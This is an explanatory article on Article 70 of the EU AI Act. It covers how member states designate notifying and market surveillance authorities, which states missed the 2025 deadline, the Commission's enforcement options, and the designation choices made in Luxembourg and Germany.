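# Article 70 of the EU AI Act: how member states designate their national AI authorities

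## What does Article 70 require of member states?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last main stage starting on 2 August 2028. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or a safety component in a surgical robot, must meet detailed requirements before they can be sold. Some other systems have transparency duties, and most have no special duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

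Article 70 requires each member state to set up the national part of the AI Act's enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises general-purpose models and, since July 2026, some AI systems. National authorities supervise the rest. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' view that the national part still dominates, which could lead to uneven enforcement across the EU.

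### From certification to complaint

The Act uses "national competent authority" for two kinds of authority. A notifying authority decides which testing organisations may certify high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority investigates systems already on the market or in use, orders corrections and enforces penalties.

For example, a company might make football stadium cameras that identify people at a distance by their faces (assuming that data protection law permits this). Annex III of the Act lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. Before anyone can certify the cameras, a testing organisation must apply to a notifying authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 28* text, the authority assesses the organisation, or the state lets its national accreditation body do so, and officials who did not carry out the assessment must then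 take the decision. To avoid conflicts of interest, the authority may not sell testing or consultancy itself. Once it has approved the organisation, it notifies the Commission and the other states, and the organisation becomes a "notified body".

The camera company can now go to any notified body, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the company may assess itself instead if it has fully applied harmonised European standards. Where no such standards or equivalent specifications exist, the outside check is compulsory. If the customer is a police force, the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, so the same authority certifies the system and later supervises it. Providers of recruitment software, exam scoring and the other non-biometric uses listed in Annex III assess themselves without a notified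 body, which leaves the market surveillance authority as the main outside control.

Suppose the cameras, once on sale, keep mistaking one supporter for a man with a stadium ban. He can complain to the market surveillance authority, as can any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement. Under the provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take his complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the provision does not guarantee him a decision. The authority can demand the documentation and the company's training and testing data sets. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge conformity and the other evidence has proved insufficient. If it finds a breach, it can order corrections and impose a fine.

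### The nine paragraphs of Article 70

The European Commission's *Article 70* gives the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, every member state must have one or more authorities of each kind, notifying and market surveillance. A state can create new agencies or use existing ones, and it may assign the tasks to one authority or several. The authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. The paragraph has no rules on terms of office, dismissal or instructions from ministers, so states have a good deal of room to decide how much distance from government is enough.

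Under paragraph 2, member states must tell the Commission which authorities they have chosen, what each one does, and any later changes. They must also publish electronic contact details and choose one market surveillance authority as the single point of contact. The Commission publishes a list of these contact points. In March 2026, the list covered eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

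Article 70 does not describe the contact point's work, but the *Single Point of Contact* page of Germany's contact point, the Bundesnetzagentur (the federal network regulator), shows what it does in practice. The regulator collects the names, responsibilities and addresses of the other German authorities, passes them to the Commission and publishes them. It is Germany's point of contact for the EU institutions, the AI Office and other member states, and it files the reports that other authorities do not file themselves. These are coordinating tasks, and Article 70 gives the contact point no power over the other regulators.

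Paragraph 3 is about resources. Authorities need adequate money, technical means and infrastructure, and enough staff "permanently available" who between them understand:

- AI technologies, data and data computing
- personal data protection and cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- health and safety risks
- the relevant standards and legal requirements

States must assess these competence and resource requirements every year and update them if necessary. Under paragraph 6, they also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on their authorities' finances and staff and assess whether these are adequate, and must do so every two years after that. The next report is due on 2 August 2027. Neither paragraph sets a minimum budget or headcount, and each state judges the adequacy of its own authorities' resources. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative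 per state, for discussion and "possible recommendations".

National authorities must maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity (paragraph 4) and follow the Act's confidentiality rules (paragraph 5). The Commission helps them exchange experience (paragraph 7). They may advise businesses, particularly small ones, on how to apply the Act (paragraph 8). Paragraph 9 makes the European Data Protection Supervisor the competent authority for the EU's own institutions.

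### What was due on 2 August 2025

Article 70 sets the date of 2 August 2025 only for publishing contact details and for the first report on resources, although people usually describe it as the deadline for the whole article. The duties to designate authorities, choose a single point of contact and communicate both to the Commission have no date of their own. Zenner (2024) lists them under "no concrete time frame" in *The AI Act*, an inventory of 88 national responsibilities under the law.

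The distinction makes little practical difference. In its original form, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, Article 113 made the whole chapter containing Article 70 applicable from 2 August 2025, with no grace period. A state also cannot publish contact details for authorities it has not chosen. The European Commission treats the date as a deadline for designation in its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and warns on its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that missed it.

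In *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter that Director-General Roberto Viola signed on 25 June 2025, the European Commission asked governments to send their list of authorities, including the contact point, their report on resources and their national rules on penalties by the 2 August deadline. It also asked for the legal act behind each designation. States that had not yet adopted one were to describe the steps taken and those remaining, the expected date, and any political factors that might affect it, so the Commission evidently expected some states to be late. A state could therefore send its list on time without having designated its authorities, if no legal act had yet given the listed bodies their powers.

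### How free is the choice?

Article 70 alone leaves member states almost free to choose which body to designate. Zenner mentions competition, data protection and cybersecurity authorities as candidates. Article 74 narrows the choice for three groups of high-risk systems by setting a default authority for each, and the European Commission's *Article 74* shows that the three defaults are not equally binding.

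Some products, such as medical devices, lifts and radio equipment, already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I. For AI in these products, the market surveillance authority is the one that already enforces those laws. A state may designate a different authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination with the sectoral authorities.

In finance, the default authority is the financial supervisor, but only where the AI system is directly connected with the financial service. That includes a bank's credit scoring but presumably not its software for sorting job applications, which would go to whichever authority handles employment. For financial services too, a state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Viola's letter asked states to justify any departure from either default.

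The strictest rule covers law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, along with biometric systems used for those purposes. A state must appoint either a data protection authority or another body under the conditions that Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement set for supervisory authorities. Those conditions include freedom from outside instructions and rules on how members gain and lose office. A ministry department could hardly meet them, and the rule has no exception for "appropriate circumstances". Article 74 also bars the authorities from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

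In its letter, the Commission asked states to provide, by August 2025, the legal basis for appointing the authorities that supervise police and migration systems. This ruled out the argument that states had an extra year to choose those authorities because Article 74, unlike Article 70, belongs to a chapter that became applicable only on 2 August 2026.

On a literal reading, the defaults spread the work over a great many offices. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, surely overestimates the number. It counts the authorities for 38 categories of product, including tobacco and textile labelling, whereas Section A of Annex I now contains eleven laws. But the article is right that even a state with a single lead authority will normally have several market surveillance authorities under the Act, unless it uses the exceptions.

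### The fundamental rights authorities of Article 77

Article 77 also required states to draw up a second list, of public bodies that already supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The Austrian government explains in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* that these bodies' powers must come from existing national legislation. They use information gathered under the AI Act in their existing work but do not enforce the Act itself. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, they can ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests of a high-risk system.

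The list of Article 77 bodies was due on 2 November 2024, nine months before the date in Article 70. By June 2026, all 27 states had named these bodies, but only nine had clearly settled their authorities under Article 70, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The gap is not surprising, because the Article 77 bodies already have their powers and listing them requires no new law.

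Rights bodies and market surveillance authorities now depend on each other more than before. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording side by side. Previously, a rights body could request documentation on Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, it has had to make its requests under the Act to that authority, which must hand over the documentation and, if necessary, get it from the company first. In a state without a market surveillance authority, a rights body has nobody to ask under the Act, although it keeps any power it has under other laws to approach companies directly.

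### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The change to Article 77 came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July. Its only amendment to Article 70 is in paragraph 8, which allows authorities to give advice, particularly to smaller firms. The amendment adds "small mid-cap enterprises", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business, to that group.

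A new rule in Article 28 affects designation. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), testing organisations can now make a single application for approval under both the AI Act and a product safety law, where the product law provides for one. The notifying authority under the product law handles that application unless the state picks another authority. Germany had already planned to reuse its existing authorities in this way, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page.

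The larger shift is in who supervises what. Under the new wording in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep several kinds of system that would otherwise move to Brussels because of who built the model:

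- AI in products under the Annex I laws
- critical infrastructure
- systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide, and those that financial institutions provide in connection with their services
- the administration of justice

The AI Office has authority over a system's provider, but over the system's users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. An employer that uses another company's chatbot to rank applicants therefore remains under national supervision, even when the chatbot's maker is not.

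A national authority that suspects an infringement by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. It must send the request through the single point of contact, so a state that has not designated one has no prescribed way to make such a request. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. The procedural rules for the Office's new powers were still unfinished in the autumn, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) on 19 November.

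The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk rules, by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. The main dates in the European Commission timeline are now as follows.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; national authorities and penalties |
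| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

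Late designation was one of the reasons for the postponement. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" alongside the late arrival of technical standards. The regulation gave companies more time but did not change the states' own deadline of 2 August 2025. It also did not postpone enforcement of the original prohibitions, which began on 2 August 2026. Since then, a state that has designated no market surveillance authority has had no national body with the power to enforce those prohibitions for AI systems outside the AI Office's remit.

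## Which states missed the deadline, and how has the Commission responded?

At least 21 of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute tracker, only nine states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026. Three of the nine were late, with laws that entered into force in October 2025 (Italy), November 2025 (Slovenia) and January 2026 (Finland). The other six are Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Malta, and some of them may also have missed the deadline. Hungary had not named an authority ten days before it, and Denmark has designated authorities for only part of the Act. The Commission has so far responded mainly by sending reminders.

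### The count from July 2025 to autumn 2026

Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, searched official websites, press articles and legal blogs for each state's plans as they stood on 23 July 2025. At that point 21 states had not submitted an implementing law (a different count from the 21 above), and 13 had not announced their authorities. The other 14 had some sort of plan, but two of these plans lacked government backing. Bulgaria's came from a minor party, and Germany's dated from before the 2025 federal election. Pinto used only public documents, often in machine translation, so a government still negotiating in private would count as having no plan.

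Kroet reports in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* that the Commission's public list of single points of contact covered seven states in September 2025: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By March 2026 Marcelin counted eight, with Italy the only addition.

Besides the nine "clear" states, the June 2026 tracker lists 12 with "partial clarity", which had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two kinds of authority. This group included Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, so Italy was the only one of the EU's six largest economies that had finished. The remaining six states had designated no authorities: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

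The most recent EU-wide figures look much better, but they evidently include bodies that governments are expected to choose. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) presents a database, published on 1 September, of 72 bodies in 30 countries (the member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It puts only two of the 30 countries in the "pending or undefined" category. It lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having a centralised model, although the tracker found no designated authority in any of them in June. Twelve of the 72 entries have no primary source.

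The tracker's count of nine completed designations is still the best available, though it is probably now too low. Germany was in the middle group in June, and by July the Bundesnetzagentur was describing the work of a German contact point.

### Why the Commission's list and the tracker disagree

In April 2026 the European Commission's list had eight entries, three of them with an asterisk to show that the national decision was pending. Two months later, the tracker listed nine clear states. Only five states are in both groups, so the difference between the totals does not show that one more state had complied.

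| States | Commission's list, April 2026 | Tracker, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania | Listed | Clear |
| Slovenia | Listed as pending | Clear |
| Latvia | Listed | Partial |
| Luxembourg, Spain | Listed as pending | Partial |
| Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta | Not listed | Clear |
| The other 15 | Not listed | Nine partial, six unclear |

The Commission's list and the tracker differ partly because they use different criteria. The Commission lists contact points, including those a state has chosen but not yet confirmed in law, while the tracker rates a state as clear only if it has designated both kinds of authority. Spain has had an AI supervisory agency since 2023, which serves as its contact point, but its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. Luxembourg had a bill before parliament and no final designation of either kind.

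The discrepancy over Latvia is harder to explain. The Commission lists its Consumer Rights Protection Centre without an asterisk, while the tracker cites only a ministry report that suggests the centre for the role. Latvia may have settled its contact point but not its notifying authority, or the tracker's entry may be out of date.

Timing explains the remaining discrepancies, but the two months between April and June are not the cause. Denmark's and Finland's laws were in force well before April, and Hungary's decree dates from 2025. Slovenia's law had been in force for about five months when the Commission still marked its choice as pending. The delay must have occurred between the national decision and its publication on the Commission's website. Cabas Arráiz, who also found authorities in national law that were missing from the Commission's portals, attributes this to normal administrative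 lag during formal notification. Some states may have been slow to notify, and the Commission may sometimes have been slow to check or publish.

The list is still useful for finding out whom to contact, but it does not accurately measure compliance because it omits some states with a law in force and includes some without one.

### Denmark's partial designation

Denmark shows that a country rated "clear" can still have a gap. Its Law No. 467 took effect on 2 August 2025, the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, the law named three market surveillance authorities: the Data Protection Authority, the Court Administration and, as coordinator, the Agency for Digital Government. The agency is also Denmark's contact point and notifying authority. On paper, Denmark had done everything Article 70 requires.

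A year later the Act's transparency rules began to apply, requiring chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine and deepfakes to carry a label. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a news report of 6 August, quotes the Danish digital ministry as saying that work on appointing the supervisors was still under way. The previous government had introduced a bill on Danish supervision of the Act, but the bill lapsed at the general election in March 2026. The ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, in October at the earliest.

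The ministry's answer implies that the designations in Law No. 467 do not cover the transparency rules. The designations presumably cover the prohibited practices, since the prohibitions and a general duty on AI literacy were the only rules for AI systems that applied when the law took effect. Denmark therefore had three market surveillance authorities in August 2026, but none was clearly responsible for enforcing the requirement to label deepfakes.

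Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau that a citizen who discovers such a deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business association Dansk Industri objected that companies cannot postpone their own compliance to "the coming parliamentary year" and should be able to expect guidance from an authority when new rules start to apply.

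### How the Commission keeps track

The Commission sent Roberto Viola's letter to the permanent representations of all 27 states on 26 June 2025, a little over five weeks before the deadline. It called the letter a "courtesy reminder" in the email's subject line.

In the annex, the European Commission asked for the names of the authorities, the legal acts behind them, the scope of each authority's competences, and the legal basis for its investigative powers. States also had to describe how their notifying authorities avoid conflicts of interest, who takes the final decisions, and what expertise the staff have in AI and fundamental rights. *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready for AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that governments had also received a detailed template for assessing whether their authorities were adequate. The Commission was trying to find out whether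 the authorities existed and could do the job, but it relied on governments to assess themselves.

A copy of the European Commission letter in an Estonian government register shows that Estonia's representation in Brussels forwarded it to the justice and digital ministry the same day, with a one-line note giving the deadline as 2 August. Almost a year later, the tracker still listed Estonia among the six states without any authority.

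The day before the deadline, the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) repeated that national authorities had to be in place and announced that the European AI Board was fully operational. The Board brings governments together regularly, but its role is advisory, as Marcelin notes, and it cannot order a state to designate an authority. States can take part without having an authority. Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece each sent a ministry or other central government office to the Board's meeting in September 2024. At the tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, member states exchanged experience on market surveillance and prohibited practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but states without a market surveillance authority can have had little to contribute.

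When enforcement began in August 2026, EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) noted that effective enforcement would also depend on states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources. It still named no state that had failed to do so.

### The infringement procedure

The Commission's legal remedy is the infringement procedure under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EU Reporter's *Commission to adopt monthly infringements package* sets out its three stages:

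1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, which explains the suspected breach.
2. If the reply does not satisfy it, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, a formal finding that the state is breaking EU law.
3. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can refer the case to the EU Court of Justice.

A state normally has two months to respond to each of the first two documents. If it loses in court and still does nothing, the Commission can open a second case under Article 260 and request financial penalties.

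The Commission has a faster route to fines for directives. A directive sets a result, and each state must pass its own law to achieve it and notify the Commission of that law. If a state fails to notify, Article 260(3) allows the Commission to ask for a fine the first time it goes to court. In its *July infringements package* (2026), for example, the European Commission sent reasoned opinions to five states that had not notified their laws under a directive on reporting requirements, and warned that it would request financial sanctions if it referred them to court.

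The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly and states have no transposing law to notify. The Commission therefore cannot use the faster route, even though most states need a national law to give their authorities powers. Before a state had to pay a penalty over Article 70, the Commission would have to win a first case, establish that the state had not complied with the judgment, and win a second case.

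That can take years. In the July package, the Commission referred Romania to the Court over late payments to pharmacies, 27 months after its first letter. Belgium lost a similar case in June 2025 and received the first warning of the penalty stage only in July 2026. But Slovakia changed its rules a week after the Commission wrote to it on 29 April 2026 about higher fuel prices for foreign drivers.

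As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a procedure over Article 70. This is hard to confirm because its regular packages publicise only key decisions, and the rest appear only in its register. The letters reported in September in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) concerned directives on subjects such as electricity and hydrogen markets.

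The Commission does act against states for this kind of failure under other regulations. In July it opened a case against Bulgaria for, among other things, not designating an authority under the 2019 regulation on explosives precursors. In a closer parallel, on 19 November it sent letters of formal notice to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate authorities under the Deforestation Regulation or to notify the Commission of them, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria received its letter even though it had designated authorities for every commodity except rubber. If the Commission applied the same standard to the AI Act, Denmark's partial designation would not protect it.

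The deadline under the Deforestation Regulation was 30 December 2023, and the Commission sent its letters almost three years later. At the same pace, the first letters on Article 70 would arrive in mid-2028, after the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III have started to apply. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast, and the Commission could act earlier. But a government that has followed these cases has little reason to fear a fine soon.

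### Reasons for the delay

Elections and slow legislation explain part of the delays. Denmark's second bill lapsed because of an election, and Germany's first draft predated a change of government. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024 but still had no final law in June 2026. The Netherlands published draft legislation only in April 2026, eight months after the deadline. Hungary designated its authorities by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, both of which are usually quicker than an act of parliament.

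Governments also disagreed internally about which authorities to designate. In Austria, the opposition Greens, Grüne (2026), said in a press release of 30 July that the government had wasted a year on disputes over competence and empty promises. There was still no government bill, and it was unclear when consultation on one would start. An opposition party has reason to be harsh, but the basic facts match the tracker. Austria did have a candidate, since a 2023 government package had indicated that the AI Service Desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually become a market surveillance authority.

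Member states also had a large workload. Article 70 is one of 88 national responsibilities that Zenner counted in the Act, some with tight deadlines.

Uncertainty about the Act probably made it easier for states to wait. In September 2025, six weeks after the deadline, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules, and on the same day the Commission opened a consultation on simplifying EU digital law. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI changed the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, but not until July 2026. A ministry could reasonably argue that the Act might change while it was drafting its national law. The events of September do not explain why so many states were already behind schedule in July 2025.

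### What a missing authority changes

A company's duties under the Act apply whether or not its government has designated an authority. The prohibitions and transparency rules apply in Austria just as they do in Italy. Without a designated authority in its own country, a company does not face investigation or fines there for now, but it also has no official body there to ask what the rules mean. If it also sells in other member states, it still has to deal with their authorities.

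Treating the gap as an amnesty would be risky, because once a state designates an authority, that authority can immediately investigate a company that is still breaking the rules. Whether it could also fine the company for conduct before the designation would presumably depend on national penalty rules, which many of the same states had yet to adopt.

The lack of a notifying authority mainly hurts testing organisations, which cannot become notified bodies through their own state. Companies that need a certificate can use a notified body elsewhere in the EU, though this may cost more and involve working in another language.

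The AI Office in Brussels supervises some AI systems in every member state, so Süleyman Zorba, the Austrian Greens' digital spokesman, slightly overstated the problem when he said that nobody in Austria would enforce the new rules. If an Austrian finds that a chatbot has posed as a human, where she can complain depends on who built it. If the chatbot's maker also developed the underlying model, she can report the maker through the complaint tool that the AI Office launched in August 2026. If an Austrian retailer built the chatbot on another company's model, the complaint belongs with a national authority, and Austria had none as of 30 July.

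She may still have a remedy under other laws. A data protection authority can act if the retailer misused her personal data, and consumer law may help if the chatbot misled her about a purchase. Neither route enforces the AI Act's duty to tell her she was talking to a machine.

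## Should a data protection authority, a telecoms regulator or another existing body lead?

On 16 July 2024, about two weeks before the AI Act entered into force, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asked member states to give data protection authorities a leading part in enforcing it. The Board is the EU body in which those authorities act together. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, lists the main recommendations of Statement 3/2024:

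- States should designate data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes.
- They should consider doing the same for other Annex III systems that affect people's rights over their personal data.
- A data protection authority with this role should also be the single point of contact.
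- Market surveillance authorities and other regulators, such as those for competition and financial services, need clear procedures for working together.

The European Data Protection Board recommended that data protection authorities supervise AI used in policing, border management and justice, although Article 74 also allows other equally independent bodies to do so. For uses such as recruitment and education, the Board only asked states to consider this.

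According to Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*, the Board's main argument was that data protection authorities already had experience dealing with AI's effects on fundamental rights. Many AI systems that make decisions about people process personal data, so the authorities had been investigating such systems for years. In 2023, for example, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. The Board also cited the authorities' independence from government, which EU law already guarantees.

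A third argument was convenience. A company whose recruitment software processes applicants' data could deal with one authority under both data protection law and the AI Act, and so could a rejected applicant. The argument is weaker for a lift or an industrial machine, where there may be no personal data and another regulator already checks the product.

The EDPB was not a neutral adviser, because its members would gain power from its recommendations. But it did not suggest that they could do the work alone. In a November 2024 reply to the AI Office, it stressed cooperation with the Office and the European AI Board, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities*.

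### The case against data protection authorities

In the notes to its 2026 AI bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the German government objected that data protection authorities have no experience of regulating products. Market surveillance includes anonymous test purchases, laboratory tests and work with customs, none of which is a normal part of enforcing data protection law. BVDW, an industry association for the digital economy, also doubted that the authorities could easily extend their expertise to products in its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchfuehrung der KI Verordnung* (2025).

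The government's second objection was that it expected a shortage of AI specialists and did not want several authorities competing for them. This is a good argument against dividing the work, but not for choosing one lead authority over another, since a data protection authority with all the powers would avoid the competition just as well.

The government also said that data protection authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights, while the AI Act is meant to create uniform market rules and legal certainty that encourage innovation. The contrast implies that it expected these authorities to take a tougher line, though it did not openly call them too strict.

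Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, called this a problematic generalisation in her statement to a Bundestag committee, *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026). She argued that the AI Act is partly meant to protect fundamental rights, and that it uses the independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for the most sensitive systems. Her reply is convincing on the Act's aims, but it does not show that her office knows how to test products.

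### Luxembourg: the data protection authority

Luxembourg's plan is close to what the Board recommended. The government's bill 8476 dates from 23 December 2024, according to Arendt's *New Luxembourg bill designates national authorities under the AI act*. The bill would make the data protection authority, the Commission nationale pour la protection des données (CNPD), the default market surveillance authority and the contact point, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*.

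Other regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors. National Law Review lists the financial supervisor for AI directly connected with financial services, the insurance supervisor for insurance, and the audiovisual authority for some transparency and media matters. The bill names three notifying authorities: the national accreditation office, the government's data protection commissioner for the public sector, and a new agency for medicines and health products. According to Mondaq's *New Luxembourg bill designates national authorities under the AI act*, the CNPD would act as a notified body, as the Act provides, for high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use.

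Luxembourg's Chambre de Commerce and Chambre des Métiers, in their *Avis commun* (2025), welcomed the government's wish to move quickly and approved the bill, subject to their comments. They wanted excellent authorities and attractive regulatory sandboxes to make the country a European hub for AI. The CNPD (2025) began its general remarks with a constitutional point about which tasks and powers of a public body the law itself must set out.

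In 2026, Luxembourg's bill 8476 met an obstacle unrelated to the CNPD's suitability. Parliament normally votes twice on a bill, at least three months apart, unless the Conseil d'État (Council of State) agrees to waive the second vote. In July, the Conseil d'État (2026) refused to waive it until a separate law creating the medicines agency was in force, because a state cannot designate an agency that does not exist. The bill was still pending on 28 August, the date of parliament's print of the opinion.

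The refusal can only delay the bill, since parliament can still hold the second vote. Parliament could presumably also remove the medicines agency from the bill and designate it later. As of August, the CNPD was waiting for its AI powers partly because of a notifying authority for medical devices.

### Germany: the network regulator

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the sixteen federal states (Länder), approved it on 10 July. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that an attempt to send it to the two chambers' mediation committee failed. The law's central part is the KI-MIG, an act on AI market surveillance and innovation, which took effect on 29 July, almost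 a year after the Article 70 deadline.

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur the contact point and the default market surveillance authority, with several exceptions.

| AI systems | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| All systems without a special rule, including recruitment and education | Bundesnetzagentur |
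| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity | The federal financial supervisor BaFin, or another competent financial supervisor |
| Law enforcement, migration, borders, justice and democratic processes | An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Systems that public bodies of the Länder provide or use | Authorities chosen by each of the Länder |
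| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Media authorities of the Länder |

In Germany, notifying authorities for regulated products also remain responsible for those products. The federal cybersecurity office acts as the notifying authority for biometric systems until the country names its authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The government called this a hybrid approach. In its reply to the Bundesrat, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, it argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the toy or medical device that contains it, and that companies would keep the regulators they knew. It rejected a single authority for all AI mainly because it could not set one up before the EU deadline. That reason was weak because the bill dates from 2026, when the deadline had already passed.

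Without putting a data protection authority in charge, Germany has partly achieved the Board's aim of a single contact. Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must pass the complaint to the responsible authority and tell the complainant which authority has it.

### Why the Länder wanted fewer powers

The Länder objected to the bill because it gave them too much to do. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat (2026) asked the federal government to take over responsibility for AI in regulated products and to look for a way to centralise the rest. The Landesregierung von Baden-Württemberg had also proposed, in *Entschließung des Bundesrates*, enforcement at EU or federal level.

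The Bundesrat feared that authorities across the country would examine the same system and reach different conclusions. It gave the example of tax software that one of the Länder develops for all the others, which up to sixteen authorities might have to assess. It also called the federal estimate of €28,000 in one-off costs for the Länder unrealistic. It asked for a year to set up the new authorities, but the final law allowed only one day.

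The government replied that it had serious constitutional doubts about a federal authority supervising public bodies of the Länder. Germany's constitution generally forbids "mixed administration", in which federal and state authorities share decisions that belong to one of them. This objection is substantial for police or school software that the Länder use, but it does not explain why the Bundesnetzagentur could not supervise AI in privately made products. For those, the government cited the benefits of sector expertise.

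The same constitutional rule limits the new coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre can advise other authorities and encourage them to interpret the Act in the same way, but it cannot give the Länder instructions. It could not, for example, settle a disagreement between Bavaria and Saxony about the same police software. The Bundesrat had wanted a binding "one checks for all" system, under which authorities would accept each other's assessments.

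In June, the Bundestag's digital committee proposed amendments to improve coordination, including one for a joint federal-state committee on AI (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The centre may set up this joint committee but does not have to, and the law gives the joint committee no power to overrule anyone.

Another amendment requires the government to review the structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. The high-risk rules for Annex III will have applied for less than two months by then. More evidence should be available for a second review, due within three years.

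The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says that the Länder can choose to delegate their supervisory powers to it. The Bundesrat had asked for an explicit clause allowing this by treaty, but the law's section on market surveillance contains none, so a transfer would presumably need a separate legal basis.

### Is the German chamber independent enough?

For police, migration and justice systems, the main question is whether the new chamber meets the strict conditions in Article 74. Comments from Hamburg on a draft of the law called the plan a breach of that article. The Bundesrat more cautiously asked the government to check the chamber's legality and consider involving data protection authorities, to avoid an infringement procedure. The government replied that it had already checked and that the chamber met the conditions.

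The chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. It may not seek or accept instructions, and staff answer only to its members while working for it. It must report to the Bundestag every year. These rules address political interference in individual cases.

They are less complete on the institution itself. The directive that Article 74 refers to requires a supervisory authority to have its own staff, but the chamber uses the regulator's. The section on the chamber also has no rules on how members gain and lose office, so Germany has to rely on the rules for the agency's leadership. The government has a reasonable case that the chamber can decide freely, but it is still unclear whether a part-time role for the heads of another agency satisfies the directive.

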